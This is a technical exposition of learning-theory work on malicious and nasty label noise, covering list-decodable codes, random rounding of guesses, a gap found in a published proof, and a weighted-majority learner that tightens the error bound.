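These bounds show only that the list is short. The learner also needs an efficient way to find it, and the codewords must not be too long. The parity code's codewords are too long, since a 128-bit key would become a codeword of 2^128 bits. A random code needs only on the order of d/τ² bits, but Guruswami and Rudra (2008), in *Soft decoding, dual BCH codes, and better list-decodable ε-biased codes*, note that no known algorithm list-decodes random codes in less than exponential time.

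Guruswami and Sudan had found a compromise by combining two codes. The first, a Reed–Solomon code, treats the message as the coefficients of a polynomial over a finite field of size q and evaluates the polynomial at many points of the field. The second, a parity code, turns each value into q bits. A parity code's output is exponentially long in the length of its input, but each value contains only log₂ q bits and q is polynomial in d, so the full encoding has polynomial length.

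The decoder works backwards from the received bits. For each group of q bits, it gives every possible symbol a weight according to how well that symbol matches the group. It then finds all polynomials of sufficiently low degree whose values have a large total weight. The weights preserve information that would be lost by choosing one symbol for each group at the start, such as the fact that two symbols matched almost equally well.

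The codewords of Guruswami and Sudan have a length on the order of d²/τ⁴. Guruswami and Rudra reduced the dependence on τ to slightly more than 1/τ³, but increased the dependence on d to d³. They also gave a code whose length is proportional to d, with a factor of slightly more than 1/τ⁵. These lengths are all polynomial, which is enough for Blanc and colleagues, who treat τ as a constant.

The length of the codeword determines how much data the learner needs. Only 7% of the examples land on the key side, so the learner needs 2,000 examples per bit of the codeword to average 140 per block. If we ignore the constants in these formulas, a random code for 128-bit keys at τ = 0.05 has about 51,000 bits, and the learner would need about 100 million examples. The Guruswami–Sudan formula gives 2.6 billion bits, so the learner would need about five trillion examples, which makes it impractical even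 though it is efficient in theory.

### Reading the key from corrupted data

Blanc and colleagues' five-step learner tolerates even strong malicious noise, where the adversary knows the whole data set in advance. In the running example, an average block starts with 140 clean examples. The adversary overwrites about seven of them because their coins came up heads, which leaves about 133. Over the whole sample, the adversary can write 100 examples for every block on the key side, and it may put all of them on that side.

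The learner first removes pairs of examples that have the same input but opposite labels, until no such pair is left. If an input appears three times with the label +1 and once with −1, two of the positive copies remain. Blanc and colleagues use the term ICE algorithm, for "ignore contradictory examples", for any learner that starts this way and then runs another algorithm on the remaining data. Clean examples never contradict each other, so every deleted pair contains at least one corrupted example. At η = 0.05, the learner therefore deletes at most about 10% of its data.

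Many existing algorithms are effectively ICE algorithms. Correlational statistical query algorithms, for example, use the data only to estimate averages of g(x)·y for functions g of their choice, and a contradictory pair contributes g(x) − g(x) = 0 to such an estimate. Similarly, the later steps here compare counts of examples, and adding a contradictory pair would change none of the comparisons, so deleting such pairs does not improve the learner's accuracy. Deleting them does guarantee that the learner is an ICE algorithm, the type whose limits the construction is meant to test.

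In the second step, the learner makes a real-valued guess for each bit of the encoded key. It subtracts the number of examples labelled −1 in the block from the number labelled +1, and divides by the number of clean examples it expects there:

v = (examples labelled +1 − examples labelled −1) / 133.

The learner can calculate the 133 in advance because it knows the distribution of the inputs, the size of the key side and the noise rate. If the true bit is +1 and the adversary adds nothing to the block, v is close to 1. If the adversary spreads its examples evenly over the key side, each block receives 100 false labels, and v falls to 33/133, or about 0.25. This value is the same whether the adversary attaches the false labels to copies of clean inputs or to new inputs from the same block. With copies, the learner deletes 100 pairs and has 33 correct examples left. With new inputs, it keeps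 all the examples and subtracts the 100 false labels from the 133 correct ones.

The decoder accepts only +1 and −1, so the third step rounds each guess at random. A guess v between −1 and 1 becomes +1 with probability (1 + v)/2 and −1 otherwise, while a guess outside this range becomes whichever of +1 and −1 is nearer. If the correct bit is +1, a guess of 0.25 is rounded correctly 62% of the time. With this rounding, the adversary can make only about 38% of the bits wrong, however it distributes its examples over the blocks.

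The fourth step passes the rounded string to the list-decoder. For κ = 0.9, Blanc and colleagues use a code with τ = 0.05, which tolerates errors in 45% of the bits. This leaves some margin in case the rounding produces more errors than expected. The decoder returns every key whose codeword lies within that distance of the rounded string. The number of these keys is at most polynomial in d, and the true key is almost certainly among them.

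Unique decoding could not replace list-decoding, even with a larger key side. If the key side makes up a fraction s of the domain, the adversary can make up to η/(2s(1 − η)) of the bits wrong. Unique decoding needs this fraction to be below a quarter, so s would have to exceed 2η/(1 − η), which is 10.5% at η = 0.05. But the class must also be hard under nasty noise at rate κη, and a nasty adversary can neutralise the key side only by corrupting about half of it, so s must be below 2κη, which is less than 10% at the same η. No key side meets both conditions at any noise rate, because 2κη is always smaller than 2η/(1 − η).

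As κ approaches 1/2, the code must correct almost the maximum possible fraction of errors. With η = 0.01 and κ = 0.6, the key side is 1.1% of the domain, the adversary can make about 46% of the bits wrong, and the code must handle 48.75%. This is why Blanc and colleagues need codes that work for every constant τ > 0.

### Choosing a key from the list

In the fifth step, the learner computes the labels that each candidate key predicts for all the surviving examples, counts how many disagree with the given labels, and returns the concept with the fewest disagreements. This is ERM over a list of polynomial length instead of all 2^128 keys.

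The learner can't simply choose the candidate whose codeword is closest to the rounded string, because the adversary may have moved the string closer to a false key's codeword. Suppose the adversary picks a key whose codeword differs from the true one in half of the positions, and puts all its examples in the blocks for those positions. Each of these blocks then has 200 false labels and 133 true ones, so v is about −0.5 times the true bit, and the rounded bit is wrong three times out of four. The rounded string therefore differs from the true codeword in about 38% of its positions, but from the false one in only about 12%.

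The value-side examples distinguish the false key from the true one. Two functions from a pseudorandom family typically disagree on about half of all inputs, and clean value-side examples make up 88% of the sample, so the false key disagrees with about 44% of the data. The true key disagrees only with corrupted examples, which make up about 5%. To close this gap, an adversary would have to corrupt far more of the value side than its noise rate allows.

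Blanc and colleagues prove their guarantee without assuming that different keys give very different functions. If two keys give nearly the same function, the learner may return the wrong key, but this adds little error. Except with probability exponentially small in d, the learner's error is at most 8η + ε, apart from a term that vanishes as the sample grows.

Guruswami and Rudra describe a similar use of list-decoding in complexity theory. Problems in NP have solutions that are easy to check but may be hard to find. Given a string that agrees with an encoded solution in slightly more than half of its positions, list-decoding produces a short list of candidates, and checking each one reveals a complete solution. With the codes of Guruswami and Rudra, an encoded solution of N bits needs only slightly more than N/2 + N^(2/3) correct positions, which is roughly 51% for a million bits. For an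 NP-complete problem, finding even such a poor approximation to an encoded solution is therefore as hard as solving the problem. In the learning problem, the value side provides the check. It doesn't help an efficient learner that has no candidates, but once the learner has a list of candidate keys, a few dozen clean examples are usually enough to reject a wrong one.

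## Why round the real-valued guesses at random?

The true key appears on the learner's list only if the string given to the decoder is close enough to the true codeword. With a code that tolerates 45% wrong bits, the learner has to read at least 55% of the bits correctly, wherever the adversary puts its examples. Whether it can do so depends on how it turns the labels in each block into a single bit. With a majority vote, the natural choice, the adversary needs too few corrupted examples to make a bit wrong. Random rounding doubles the number it needs for each wrong bit.

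The examples in this section keep η = 0.05, κ = 0.9 and κ′ = 0.7, with a sample of n = 1,000,000 and a codeword of w = 1,000 bits. A codeword this short could not protect a 128-bit key against so many errors, but it simplifies the arithmetic, and the proportions are the same for longer codewords. The adversary can write about 50,000 examples, give or take 220.

### A guess with a fixed denominator

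If nobody corrupted anything, the average block would contain

R = 2κ′ηn/w

examples, which is 70 here. The coin tosses hand a fraction η of them to the adversary, so the expected number of clean survivors is R(1 − η), or 66.5. The learner's guess for block i, written v_i, is the difference between its two label counts divided by this number.

The denominator is the same for every block, however many examples remain. Dividing by the number of remaining examples would give their average label, which an adversary could easily exploit. Suppose that the true bit is +1 and the block has 66 clean examples. The adversary repeats each of their inputs with the label −1 and adds one more false example on a new input. The learner deletes 66 contradictory pairs and is left with a single example, labelled −1. The average label is then −1, the same as in a block full of clean negative examples. The fixed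 denominator instead gives a guess of −1/66.5, or about −0.015, which is rightly close to zero because the block is almost uninformative. The learner knows how many examples a block should contain, so it can tell that dozens are missing.

### Each wrong bit costs half its distance

Since the rounding rule turns a guess v between −1 and 1 into +1 with probability (1 + v)/2, the average value of the rounded bit is v itself. Let u_i be the true bit of the codeword in block i. If u_i is +1, the rounded bit is wrong with probability (1 − v_i)/2, and if u_i is −1, it is wrong with probability (1 + v_i)/2. In both cases this is half the distance between the guess and the truth:

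Pr[bit i is wrong] = ½|v_i − u_i|.

For guesses below −1 or above 1, the right-hand side is an upper bound. If such a guess has the same sign as u_i, it is never rounded wrongly, but its distance from u_i is positive. If it has the opposite sign, it is always rounded wrongly, and its distance is more than 2.

Blanc and colleagues turn this observation into a lemma about the whole string. It measures the total error of the guesses by their L1 distance from the codeword, which is the sum of |v_i − u_i| over all w blocks. Suppose that this distance is at most (1 − γ)w for some constant γ > 0. Then, except with probability exponentially small in w, the rounded string has at most

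½(1 − γ/2)w

wrong bits. (The paper writes κ for γ, but κ already stands for the ratio of the two noise rates.)

To prove the lemma, we sum the probabilities above and find that the expected number of wrong bits is at most ½(1 − γ)w. The lemma allows γw/4 more. The learner tosses a separate coin for each bit, so by Hoeffding's inequality, the number of wrong bits exceeds its expected value by t or more with probability at most exp(−2t²/w). For t = γw/4, this is exp(−γ²w/8). With γ = 0.2 and a codeword of 51,000 bits, the length estimated earlier for a random code, the probability is below 10^(−110).

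This argument does not require the guesses to be independent. The adversary may know the algorithm and the entire data set, and it can coordinate its examples across all the blocks. But the learner tosses its coins only after the data are fixed, so the adversary cannot choose its corruptions based on the outcomes. It can increase the expected number of wrong bits only by moving the guesses further from the codeword.

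If γ = 4τ, the lemma allows at most (½ − τ)w wrong bits, which is exactly the number the code tolerates. With τ = 0.05, if the total distance is at most 800, the rounded string will almost certainly have at most 450 wrong bits, so the learner succeeds.

### What 50,000 corrupted examples can do

To bound the total distance, let a_i be the number of clean examples that survive in block i before the learner deletes anything. The adversary adds b_i examples with the correct label and f_i with the false one. Deleting contradictory pairs leaves the difference between correct and false labels at a_i + b_i − f_i. Writing A for R(1 − η), the distance in this block is

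|v_i − u_i| = |a_i + b_i − f_i − A|/A ≤ |a_i − A|/A + (b_i + f_i)/A.

The first term on the right measures how far the number of clean survivors is from its average, and it becomes negligible as the sample grows. The second is the number of corrupted examples in the block divided by A. Each corrupted example lies in at most one block, so summing over the blocks gives

total distance ≤ ηn/(R(1 − η)) = w/(2κ′(1 − η)),

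apart from the random variation. In the example, this is 50,000/66.5 = 752, which is below the 800 that the lemma allows. The expected number of wrong bits is at most half of 752, or 376, compared with a decoding radius of 450.

A corrupted example adds at most 1/133 to the expected number of wrong bits, wherever the adversary puts it, and adds nothing if it is on the value side.

In a sample of this size, a block has 66.5 clean survivors on average, but the number typically differs from this by about eight. A surplus is harmless because a guess above 1 is always rounded correctly, but a shortfall makes the guess less certain. Across 1,000 blocks, shortfalls cause about 24 wrong bits even if the adversary does nothing. By attacking the blocks that are already short, the adversary can add its 376 wrong bits to these 24, for a total of about 400, which is still within the decoding radius. A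 sample 100 times as large would reduce the 24 to about two, and the proof assumes a sample large enough to make this contribution negligible.

### Why a majority vote fails

A majority vote gives each block the label that most of its examples have, which is the same as rounding v_i to its sign. If the noise is spread evenly, this works better than random rounding. With 50 false labels in every block, the correct labels outnumber the false ones by about 66 to 50, so the majority vote is wrong only on a few blocks with unusually few clean examples. Random rounding gets about 376 bits wrong on the same data.

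But the adversary decides how to spread the noise. Once a block contains one more false label than correct ones, a majority vote is certain to return the wrong bit, so the adversary can save any further false labels for other blocks. Blanc and colleagues consider a block that starts with R correct examples. To flip its bit for certain, the adversary needs R + 1 corrupted examples against a majority vote and 2R against random rounding. If it stops at R + 1, random rounding still returns the correct bit almost half the time.

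The table shows what the adversary achieves with its 50,000 examples when it attacks different numbers of blocks, assuming that every block has exactly 66.5 clean survivors. In the third column, a positive guess points towards the true bit and a negative guess points away from it.

| False labels per attacked block | Blocks attacked | Guess, relative to the true bit | Wrong bits, majority vote | Expected wrong bits, random rounding |
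|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 0.25 | 0 | 376 |
| 67 | 746 | −0.01 | 746 | 376 |
| 133 | 375 | −1 | 375 | 375 |
| 500 | 100 | −6.5 | 100 | 100 |

The first three attacks work equally well against random rounding, and overloading a few blocks wastes the adversary's examples. With a majority vote, however, the adversary can flip 746 bits, far more than the 450 the decoder can handle. It could flip about 30 more by choosing the blocks that happen to have the fewest clean examples.

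The adversary can also erase information without flipping a bit outright. With about 66 false labels, it can cancel all the clean examples in a block, which brings the guess to zero and leaves the learner tossing a fair coin. This takes half as many false labels as a certain flip and produces half a wrong bit on average. Blanc and colleagues point out that the adversary can mix erasures, flips and attacks in between. Under random rounding, all of these require the same number of false labels per wrong bit on average, so the learner does not need to know which kind it faces.

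### No other rule charges more

One might hope for a better rule, perhaps one that trusts strong guesses a little more than random rounding does. A short calculation rules this out for any method that treats each block separately. Let P(v) be the probability that the rule returns +1 when the guess is v, and call 66.5 corrupted examples one unit. If the true bit is +1, the adversary needs 1 − v units to lower the guess from 1 to v, and the bit is then wrong with probability 1 − P(v). If the true bit is −1, it needs 1 + v units to raise the guess from −1 to v, and the bit is wrong with probability P(v). Now suppose that the rule never allows more than c expected wrong bits per unit. Then

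1 − P(v) ≤ c(1 − v) and P(v) ≤ c(1 + v).

Adding the two inequalities gives 1 ≤ 2c, so c is at least ½. If c is exactly ½, the first inequality gives P(v) ≥ (1 + v)/2 and the second gives P(v) ≤ (1 + v)/2. The random rounding defined above is therefore the only rule that reaches the optimum.

A majority vote has c = 1, because the adversary can flip a bit for certain with one unit and a single extra example. Doubling each guess before rounding it at random would be a compromise. It makes fewer mistakes when the guesses are strong, but the adversary can then flip a bit for certain with 1.5 units, so it could make 501 of the 1,000 bits wrong, which is again too many for the decoder.

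### Two savings, and the construction needs both

Random rounding halves the number of wrong bits the adversary can cause, and list-decoding nearly doubles the number the learner can tolerate. Blanc and colleagues need both because of the size of the key side. If the key side makes up a fraction s of the domain, the adversary has η/(s(1 − η)) corrupted examples for each clean one there. If the learner rounded by majority vote, the adversary could flip roughly that same fraction of the bits. List-decoding requires the fraction to be below ½, so s would have to exceed 2η/(1 − η), or 10.5% at η = 0.05.

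That is above 2κη (9% here), the limit that keeps the class hard under nasty noise. Random rounding with unique decoding is subject to the same 10.5% limit, as the previous section found. A majority vote with unique decoding would need a key side of more than 21%.

With both random rounding and list-decoding, a learner can read the key if s exceeds η/(1 − η), or 5.3%, by some margin, which can be arbitrarily small. This threshold is the critical distance for malicious noise, below which the key side is useless to any learner.

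### Replacing the coins with thresholds

Learning theorists used the halving step before Blanc and colleagues did, usually in the form of a random threshold. The learner draws a threshold uniformly between −1 and 1 and returns +1 if v lies above it. This happens with probability (1 + v)/2, the same as with the biased coin. The answer is wrong only if the threshold falls between the guess and the true label. Since the interval from −1 to 1 has length 2, the probability of an error is half the distance between the guess and the label. *Noise in Classification* (2020) gives this argument and uses it to turn a polynomial fitted to noisy labels into a classifier.

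Racca, Sanyal and Singhal (2026) use the same step in *Privacy for Free in Efficient Agnostic Halfspace Learning* to learn linear threshold functions while limiting how much the output can reveal about any single example. Their algorithm fits a polynomial to the labels by minimising the average absolute difference. A linear threshold function that disagrees with a fraction p of the labels has an average difference of 2p, because −1 and +1 are two apart. Rounding at a random threshold removes this factor of two, so the final classifier's error rate can come arbitrarily close to that of the best linear threshold function. They credit the rounding bound to a 2008 paper on agnostic learning by Kalai, Klivans, Mansour and Servedio.

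Their algorithm applies one threshold to all inputs. If the learner of Blanc and colleagues did the same across all 1,000 blocks, the expected number of wrong bits would stay the same, but the errors would no longer average out. Suppose half of the codeword's bits are +1, and the adversary puts 100 false labels in each of those 500 blocks. The guesses there fall to about −0.5. Rounding each guess with its own coin flip would almost always get about 375 of these bits wrong. A single random threshold would get all 500 wrong about three quarters of the time and none wrong otherwise.

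However, a shared threshold has a different advantage: the learner can try every possibility. Some threshold must do at least as well as the average, and 1,000 guesses can produce at most 1,001 different strings as the threshold moves from −1 to 1. Racca and colleagues likewise test a grid of thresholds on fresh examples and select a good one. The key-reading learner can't directly tell which threshold worked best, since it doesn't know the codeword. But it could list-decode all the strings, pool the resulting lists and use the value-side examples to pick out the right key, as it does already. The rounding step would then use no random coins, but the learner would run the decoder up to 1,001 times instead of once.

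In the attack that defeats a majority vote, the adversary pushes 746 guesses just past the vote's threshold of 0 to the wrong side. With a threshold of ½, these guesses all round to −1 and are wrong only where the true bit is +1, while with a threshold of −½ they all round to +1 and are wrong only where the true bit is −1. The blocks that the adversary left alone have guesses near 1 or −1, so almost all of them are correct with either threshold. The two error counts therefore sum to about 746, and at least one of the two resulting strings has no more than about 373 wrong bits.

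Coding theorists use both versions. *List Decoding of Tanner and Expander Amplified Codes from Distance Certificates* (2023) randomly rounds what it calls fractional vectors so that an ordinary decoder can process them, and notes that a list-decoder would also work. *Explicit Codes approaching Generalized Singleton Bound using Expanders* (2025) does the same when the decoder has a probability distribution for each symbol instead of a definite value. Both papers then replace the random choices with thresholds, which the later one describes as standard. Rounding lets them use the decoder as a black box, so any code with an efficient decoder for wrong bits will do, even if that decoder was not designed to handle uncertain bits.

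### A missing factor in the proof

Blanc and colleagues state their result for every constant κ between ½ and 1 and for noise rates up to 0.1. The accounting above does not support this whole range. The proof in the full version of the paper defines the guess with the denominator R(1 − η), but a later step divides by R alone. This gives a total distance of w/(2κ′), which is always less than w because κ′ is more than ½, so the lemma seems to apply at every noise rate.

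With the factor 1 − η restored, the bound is w/(2κ′(1 − η)), which is less than w only if

2κ′(1 − η) > 1.

This condition requires the clean examples on the key side to outnumber the corrupted examples in the whole sample. The paper does not state it, but it comes from carrying the factor through the paper's calculation. In the running example, the left-hand side is 1.4 × 0.95 = 1.33, so the condition holds.

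For example, the condition fails at η = 0.1 and κ = 0.55, where κ′ is 0.525 and the key side makes up 10.5% of the domain. Out of a million examples, about 94,500 are clean key-side examples, and the adversary can write about 100,000. That is enough to contradict every clean key-side example, which leaves the learner with no information from the key side. A larger key side would not help, because it must stay below 2κη = 11% of the domain for the class to remain hard under nasty noise, and even at 11% only 99,000 key-side examples would be clean.

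At this noise rate, the error bound of 8η + ε is above 50%, so a learner could meet it by guessing. But the problem also occurs at lower rates, where the bound can be below 50%. At η = 0.05 and κ = 0.52, the key side makes up 5.1% of the domain and has about 48,500 clean examples, fewer than the adversary's 50,000. Once the adversary has cancelled them, an efficient learner can only guess on the value side, so its error is at least about 47%, compared with the stated bound of 40% plus ε.

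The construction needs only a narrower range of parameters. With κ′ halfway between ½ and κ, the condition becomes

κ > ½ + η/(1 − η),

which requires κ to be above 0.51 at η = 0.01, above 0.553 at η = 0.05 and above 0.611 at η = 0.1. The code must also tolerate enough wrong bits. The paper's choice of τ = (κ − ½)/8 leaves too little room near these limits, and at η = 0.05 it works only for κ above about 0.62. A code with a smaller τ closes this gap.

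For any fixed κ above ½, the condition holds whenever the noise rate is low enough. For example, a class with κ = 0.51 satisfies it at malicious noise rates below about 1%.

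## How accurate is the hypothesis picked from the list?

In its last step, the learner returns the candidate key whose concept disagrees with the fewest surviving examples. Blanc and colleagues prove that the error of this concept is at most

ε + 8η(1 + o(1)),

where o(1) stands for a term that vanishes as the sample grows. At η = 0.05 this allows an error of 40%, not much better than tossing a coin. But the weakness lies in the analysis, and a tighter argument for the same learner gives 5.3%. Replacing the last step with an algorithm that Blanc published in 2026 lowers the bound to 2.6%. Neither paper states these two results, but both follow from putting their arguments together.

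### Where the factor of eight comes from

The proof compares the surviving examples with the original clean data set. Suppose the adversary has corrupted 50 of 1,000 examples. The proof counts up to four changes for each corruption: the adversary removes a clean example and adds a false one, and the learner may then delete the false example along with one that contradicts it. For any candidate, the number of disagreements with the surviving examples therefore differs from the number with the clean data by at most 4ηn, or 200.

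The true key has no disagreements with the clean data, so by this bound it has at most 200 with the surviving examples. The winner disagrees with the surviving examples no more often than the true key does, so it also has at most 200 disagreements with them. By the same bound, the winner has at most 400 disagreements with the clean data, which is 8η of the 1,000 examples.

Part of this is double counting. A false example that the adversary adds and the learner deletes leaves no trace in the final data, so each corruption really accounts for at most two differences, which would already halve the bound to 4η. (A related learner that keeps contradictory pairs has a stated guarantee of 4η for the same reason.)

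The bound of 8η reaches 50% at η = 1/16, so the guarantee is no better than random guessing for more than a third of the noise rates that the theorem covers. The constant 8 also matters because the construction is meant to show a gap between malicious and nasty noise. In the running example, Blanc and colleagues prove that no efficient learner can bring the error below 45.5% under nasty noise at rate κη, which is only slightly worse than the 40% guaranteed under malicious noise. With κ = 0.9, the two bounds meet at a noise rate of about 5.6%, and above that rate they no longer show a gap.

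### The same learner has an error of at most 5.3%

Deleting contradictory pairs doesn't change which candidate wins. Every concept disagrees with exactly one example of each pair, so deleting 30 pairs removes exactly 30 disagreements from every candidate and the ranking stays the same. The winner is therefore also the candidate that disagrees with the fewest examples in the data as received.

The true key is on the list, so the agreement argument for empirical risk minimisation (ERM) applies directly. The chosen hypothesis is therefore wrong on at most η/(1 − η), or 5.3%, of the clean examples.

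This gives a bound on the true error if every concept the learner might return has a true error at most ε above its error on the clean examples. The clean examples are a random sample, but the adversary influences which keys appear on the list, so the condition must hold for all 2^d concepts at once, not just for a few fixed in advance. By the standard bound for finite classes, about 467,000 clean examples are enough for 128-bit keys and ε = δ = 0.01. The learner already needs far more than that to read the key, so this guarantee requires no extra examples. Apart from the small variation in the number of corrupted examples, the true error of the chosen hypothesis is at most η/(1 − η) + ε.

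If every pair of concepts in the class disagrees on more than this fraction of inputs, the chosen hypothesis must be the target, so its error is zero. Most pseudorandom families should satisfy this condition, but the definition does not guarantee it. For example, a pseudorandom family can ignore the last bit of the key. Two keys that differ only in that bit then give identical labels on the whole value side, so the learner cannot use the value side to choose between them.

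Suppose the codewords of two such keys differ in half of the blocks. The concepts then disagree on half of the key side, which is 3.5% of all inputs. The adversary puts all its examples in these blocks and labels them according to the false key. Out of every 1,000 examples, these blocks contain about 33 clean ones and 50 from the adversary. The true key therefore disagrees with 50 examples and the false key with only 33, so the learner returns the false key and has an error of 3.5%.

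### A score that allows for every candidate

A learner that must choose one of these two keys risks choosing the wrong one, but a randomised hypothesis can hedge between them. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues' earlier randomised learner had to solve what they called a "challenging combinatorial problem", and it does not appear to be efficient even with an ERM oracle. Blanc's optimal algorithm calls the oracle only O(1/ε) times.

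The algorithm looks for a function v that gives each input a number between −1 and 1. The final hypothesis rounds v(x) at random, as the learner did with its guesses for the key bits, so it answers +1 with probability (1 + v(x))/2. To judge v against a concept c, Blanc defines the loss

L(c, v) = average over the examples (x, y) of [c(x)y(2 − v(x)y) − v(x)y].

This formula becomes simpler once we separate the examples that agree with c from those that contradict it. If c(x) = y, the expression in brackets equals 2 − 2v(x)y, which is four times the probability that the hypothesis gets the example wrong. If c(x) ≠ y, it equals −2, whatever v is. The loss is therefore zero or less exactly when

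expected mistakes on the examples that agree with c ≤ ½ × number of examples that contradict c.

If v satisfies this condition for every concept in the class, it satisfies it for the target, even though the learner doesn't know which concept is the target. At most ηn examples contradict the target, so the hypothesis makes at most ηn/2 mistakes on the examples that agree with the target. These include all (1 − η)n clean examples, so the hypothesis's error on the clean examples is at most η/(2(1 − η)), or 2.6% at η = 0.05. The learner doesn't need to know the noise rate or identify any corrupted example.

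In the example with two keys, let q be the probability that the hypothesis gives the false key's label in the disputed blocks. The condition for the true key allows 25 mistakes on the 33 clean examples, so q can be at most 75%. The condition for the false key allows about 16.6 mistakes on the 50 false examples, so q must be at least 67%. Any q between 67% and 75% satisfies both conditions and gives a true error between 2.3% and 2.6%.

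### Why a suitable hypothesis always exists

Blanc proves that one function v can satisfy all the conditions together, even when there are many concepts, by treating the problem as a game. The learner picks v, and an opponent picks c to make the loss as large as possible. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the learner does as well moving first as moving second, provided that both sides may randomise. Blanc therefore only needs to show that the learner has a good reply once it knows the opponent's probabilities for the concepts.

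Let t be the average label that these concepts give to an input x, weighted by their probabilities. If 60% of the weight is on concepts that answer +1, then t = 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Suppose that the learner replies with v(x) = g(t) for some function g. The average loss on an example (x, y) is then

2ty − g(t)(t + y).

This is at most zero for y = +1 if g(t) ≥ 2t/(1 + t), and for y = −1 if g(t) ≤ 2t/(1 − t). Any function between these two curves gives the learner a good reply, whatever the labels in the data.

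At t = 0.2, g(t) must lie between the curves' values of 0.33 and 0.5, so the hypothesis must output +1 with a probability between 67% and 75%. Matching the concepts' own proportions would give 60%, which is too low, and always following the majority would give 100%, which is too high. Both curves have slope 2 at t = 0, so g must also have slope 2 there.

The hypothesis must also stay simple enough for the clean examples to represent its true error. Blanc therefore builds g from majority votes. Draw k concepts independently according to their weights, and let M_k(t) be the average outcome of their majority vote. The slope of M_k at zero is 1.5 for three concepts, 1.875 for five and 2.1875 for seven. Seven is the smallest number that reaches 2, and because it overshoots slightly, Blanc mixes in some votes by a single concept:

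g(t) = (16/19)M₇(t) + (3/19)t.

This function has slope exactly 2 at zero and stays between the two curves everywhere. At t = 0.2 it equals about 0.39, so the hypothesis answers +1 with probability 69%. With probability 16/19, the hypothesis labels a new input by drawing seven concepts and taking their majority vote. Otherwise, it draws one concept and uses its label.

The class of majorities of seven concepts has a VC dimension only a constant factor larger than that of the original class, so the sample size stays on the order of VC dimension/ε². If the learner accepts an error of 0.51 times η/(1 − η) instead of 0.5 times, the sample size grows only as roughly 1/ε.

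### Finding the weights

The minimax theorem does not tell the learner how to find v. Blanc's algorithm does this with a simple loop. It starts with all the weight on an arbitrary concept, and in round r = 1, 2, 3, … it does the following:

1. It computes t(x) from the current weights and sets v(x) = g(t(x)).
2. It finds the concept with the largest loss against v.
3. If this loss is at most ε, it stops and returns v. Otherwise, it multiplies all existing weights by 1 − 2/(r + 2) and gives the remaining weight, 2/(r + 2), to the concept it found.

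The second step is a weighted form of ERM. It looks for the concept with the largest loss, which is the one with the most weighted agreement with the data. Each example has weight 2 − v(x)y. This is 1 if the current hypothesis always labels the example correctly and 3 if it always labels it wrongly, so the search favours concepts that fit the examples the hypothesis gets wrong. An ordinary ERM oracle can approximate this search if the learner first resamples the data in proportion to the weights.

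The table shows the algorithm running on the two keys, starting with the false one and using a very small tolerance. The last two columns give the expected mistakes per 1,000 examples, counting only the examples that agree with the key in question.

| Round | Weight on the false key | Probability of the false key's label | Mistakes counted for the true key (limit 25) | Mistakes counted for the false key (limit 16.6) |
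|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 33.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 33% | 20% | 6.6 | 40.1 |
| 3 | 67% | 80% | 26.6 | 9.9 |
| 4 | 40% | 31% | 10.2 | 34.6 |
| 5 | 60% | 69% | 23.0 | 15.4 |

In each of the first four rounds, the hypothesis exceeds the limit for one key, and the algorithm shifts weight towards that key. In round 5, the hypothesis meets both limits and the algorithm stops. The error is 69% of 3.5%, or 2.4%, compared with 3.5% for the learner that returned the false key.

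Blanc proves that the loop always ends within O(1/ε) rounds by showing that it carries out the Frank–Wolfe method, a standard way to minimise a convex function. The function here is the average of G(t(x)) − 2y·t(x) over the examples, where G is an antiderivative of g. It is convex because g never decreases. Shifting weight towards a concept c lowers this function at an initial rate of at least L(c, v), so once the function is close enough to its minimum, no concept can have a large loss. This proof replaced a more ad hoc one, and Blanc credits ChatGPT-5 with suggesting the connection to Frank–Wolfe.

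The constants in the proof allow about 640/ε rounds. A loss of ε adds about ε/4 to the error, so keeping this increase below one percentage point could take up to 17,000 rounds.

The final weights in the example are 60% and 40%, the same proportions as the labels in the disputed blocks. A predictor is calibrated when its probabilities match the observed frequencies, as they do here. Blanc shows that the learner could also start from any predictor that is both calibrated and multiaccurate, meaning that its errors are almost uncorrelated with every concept in the class. Methods for finding such predictors come from work on algorithmic fairness. Applying a suitable one-to-one function g to the predictor's output then gives a hypothesis with low loss, but this approach needs more examples and more oracle calls.

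### Running the algorithm on the decoded list

The ERM oracle takes the most computation for most classes, but it is trivial to implement on the decoded list. The learner computes the labels that each candidate key predicts for all the examples and compares the weighted totals. The list has polynomial length and the loop runs O(1/ε) times, so the whole computation takes polynomial time.

The algorithm then guarantees a small loss only against the concepts on the list. This is enough because the error bound uses only the loss condition for the target, which is almost certainly on the list. The clean examples must again be representative for every hypothesis the algorithm might output. There are at most 2^(7d) majorities of seven concepts, and the error of a randomised mixture is the average of the errors of its parts. For 128-bit keys and ε = δ = 0.01, about 3.1 million clean examples are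 enough, far fewer than the learner needs for decoding. The final error is therefore at most η/(2(1 − η)) + ε, even under strong malicious noise.

The learner must run this step on the data as received, including the contradictory pairs. Each pair adds −2v(x)c(x) to the total loss, an amount that varies by concept, so deleting pairs can change the result. Suppose that a false candidate disagrees with the target on 5.3% of inputs, and the adversary contradicts all 50 clean examples there. If the learner deletes the pairs, no examples from this region remain, so the false candidate has no mistakes left to count and the algorithm could return it immediately, with an error of 5.3%. If the learner keeps the pairs, the false candidate makes 50 mistakes on examples that agree with the target. This exceeds the limit of 25, so the algorithm continues.

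The improved learner is therefore no longer an ICE algorithm, although it can still delete contradictory pairs while reading the key. The bound of η/(1 − η) + ε applies to the original ICE algorithm, unchanged. The table compares the three guarantees, leaving out ε and the vanishing terms.

| Final step | Guaranteed error | η = 0.01 | η = 0.05 | η = 1/16 | η = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest disagreements, published analysis | 8η | 8% | 40% | 50% | 80% |
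| Fewest disagreements, tighter analysis | η/(1 − η) | 1.0% | 5.3% | 6.7% | 11.1% |
| Weighted majorities of candidates | η/(2(1 − η)) | 0.5% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 5.6% |

All three rows assume that the true key is on the list, which requires a larger κ at higher noise rates, as the previous section explained.

### Why mixing concepts is not enough

Drawing one concept at random for each prediction, without majority votes, would be simpler, but it fails in general because a mixture of many concepts can be slightly wrong on every input. It does work for the two keys, where giving the false key a weight of 70% would satisfy both conditions.

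Blanc's proof uses a class in which each concept labels exactly one of k inputs +1. With k = 20 and malicious noise at rate 1/20, the adversary chooses a distribution in which the target's positive input never occurs and the other 19 inputs are equally likely. Whenever the adversary can corrupt an example, it supplies the missing input with the label −1. The learner sees all 20 inputs equally often, always labelled −1, and cannot tell which concept is the target.

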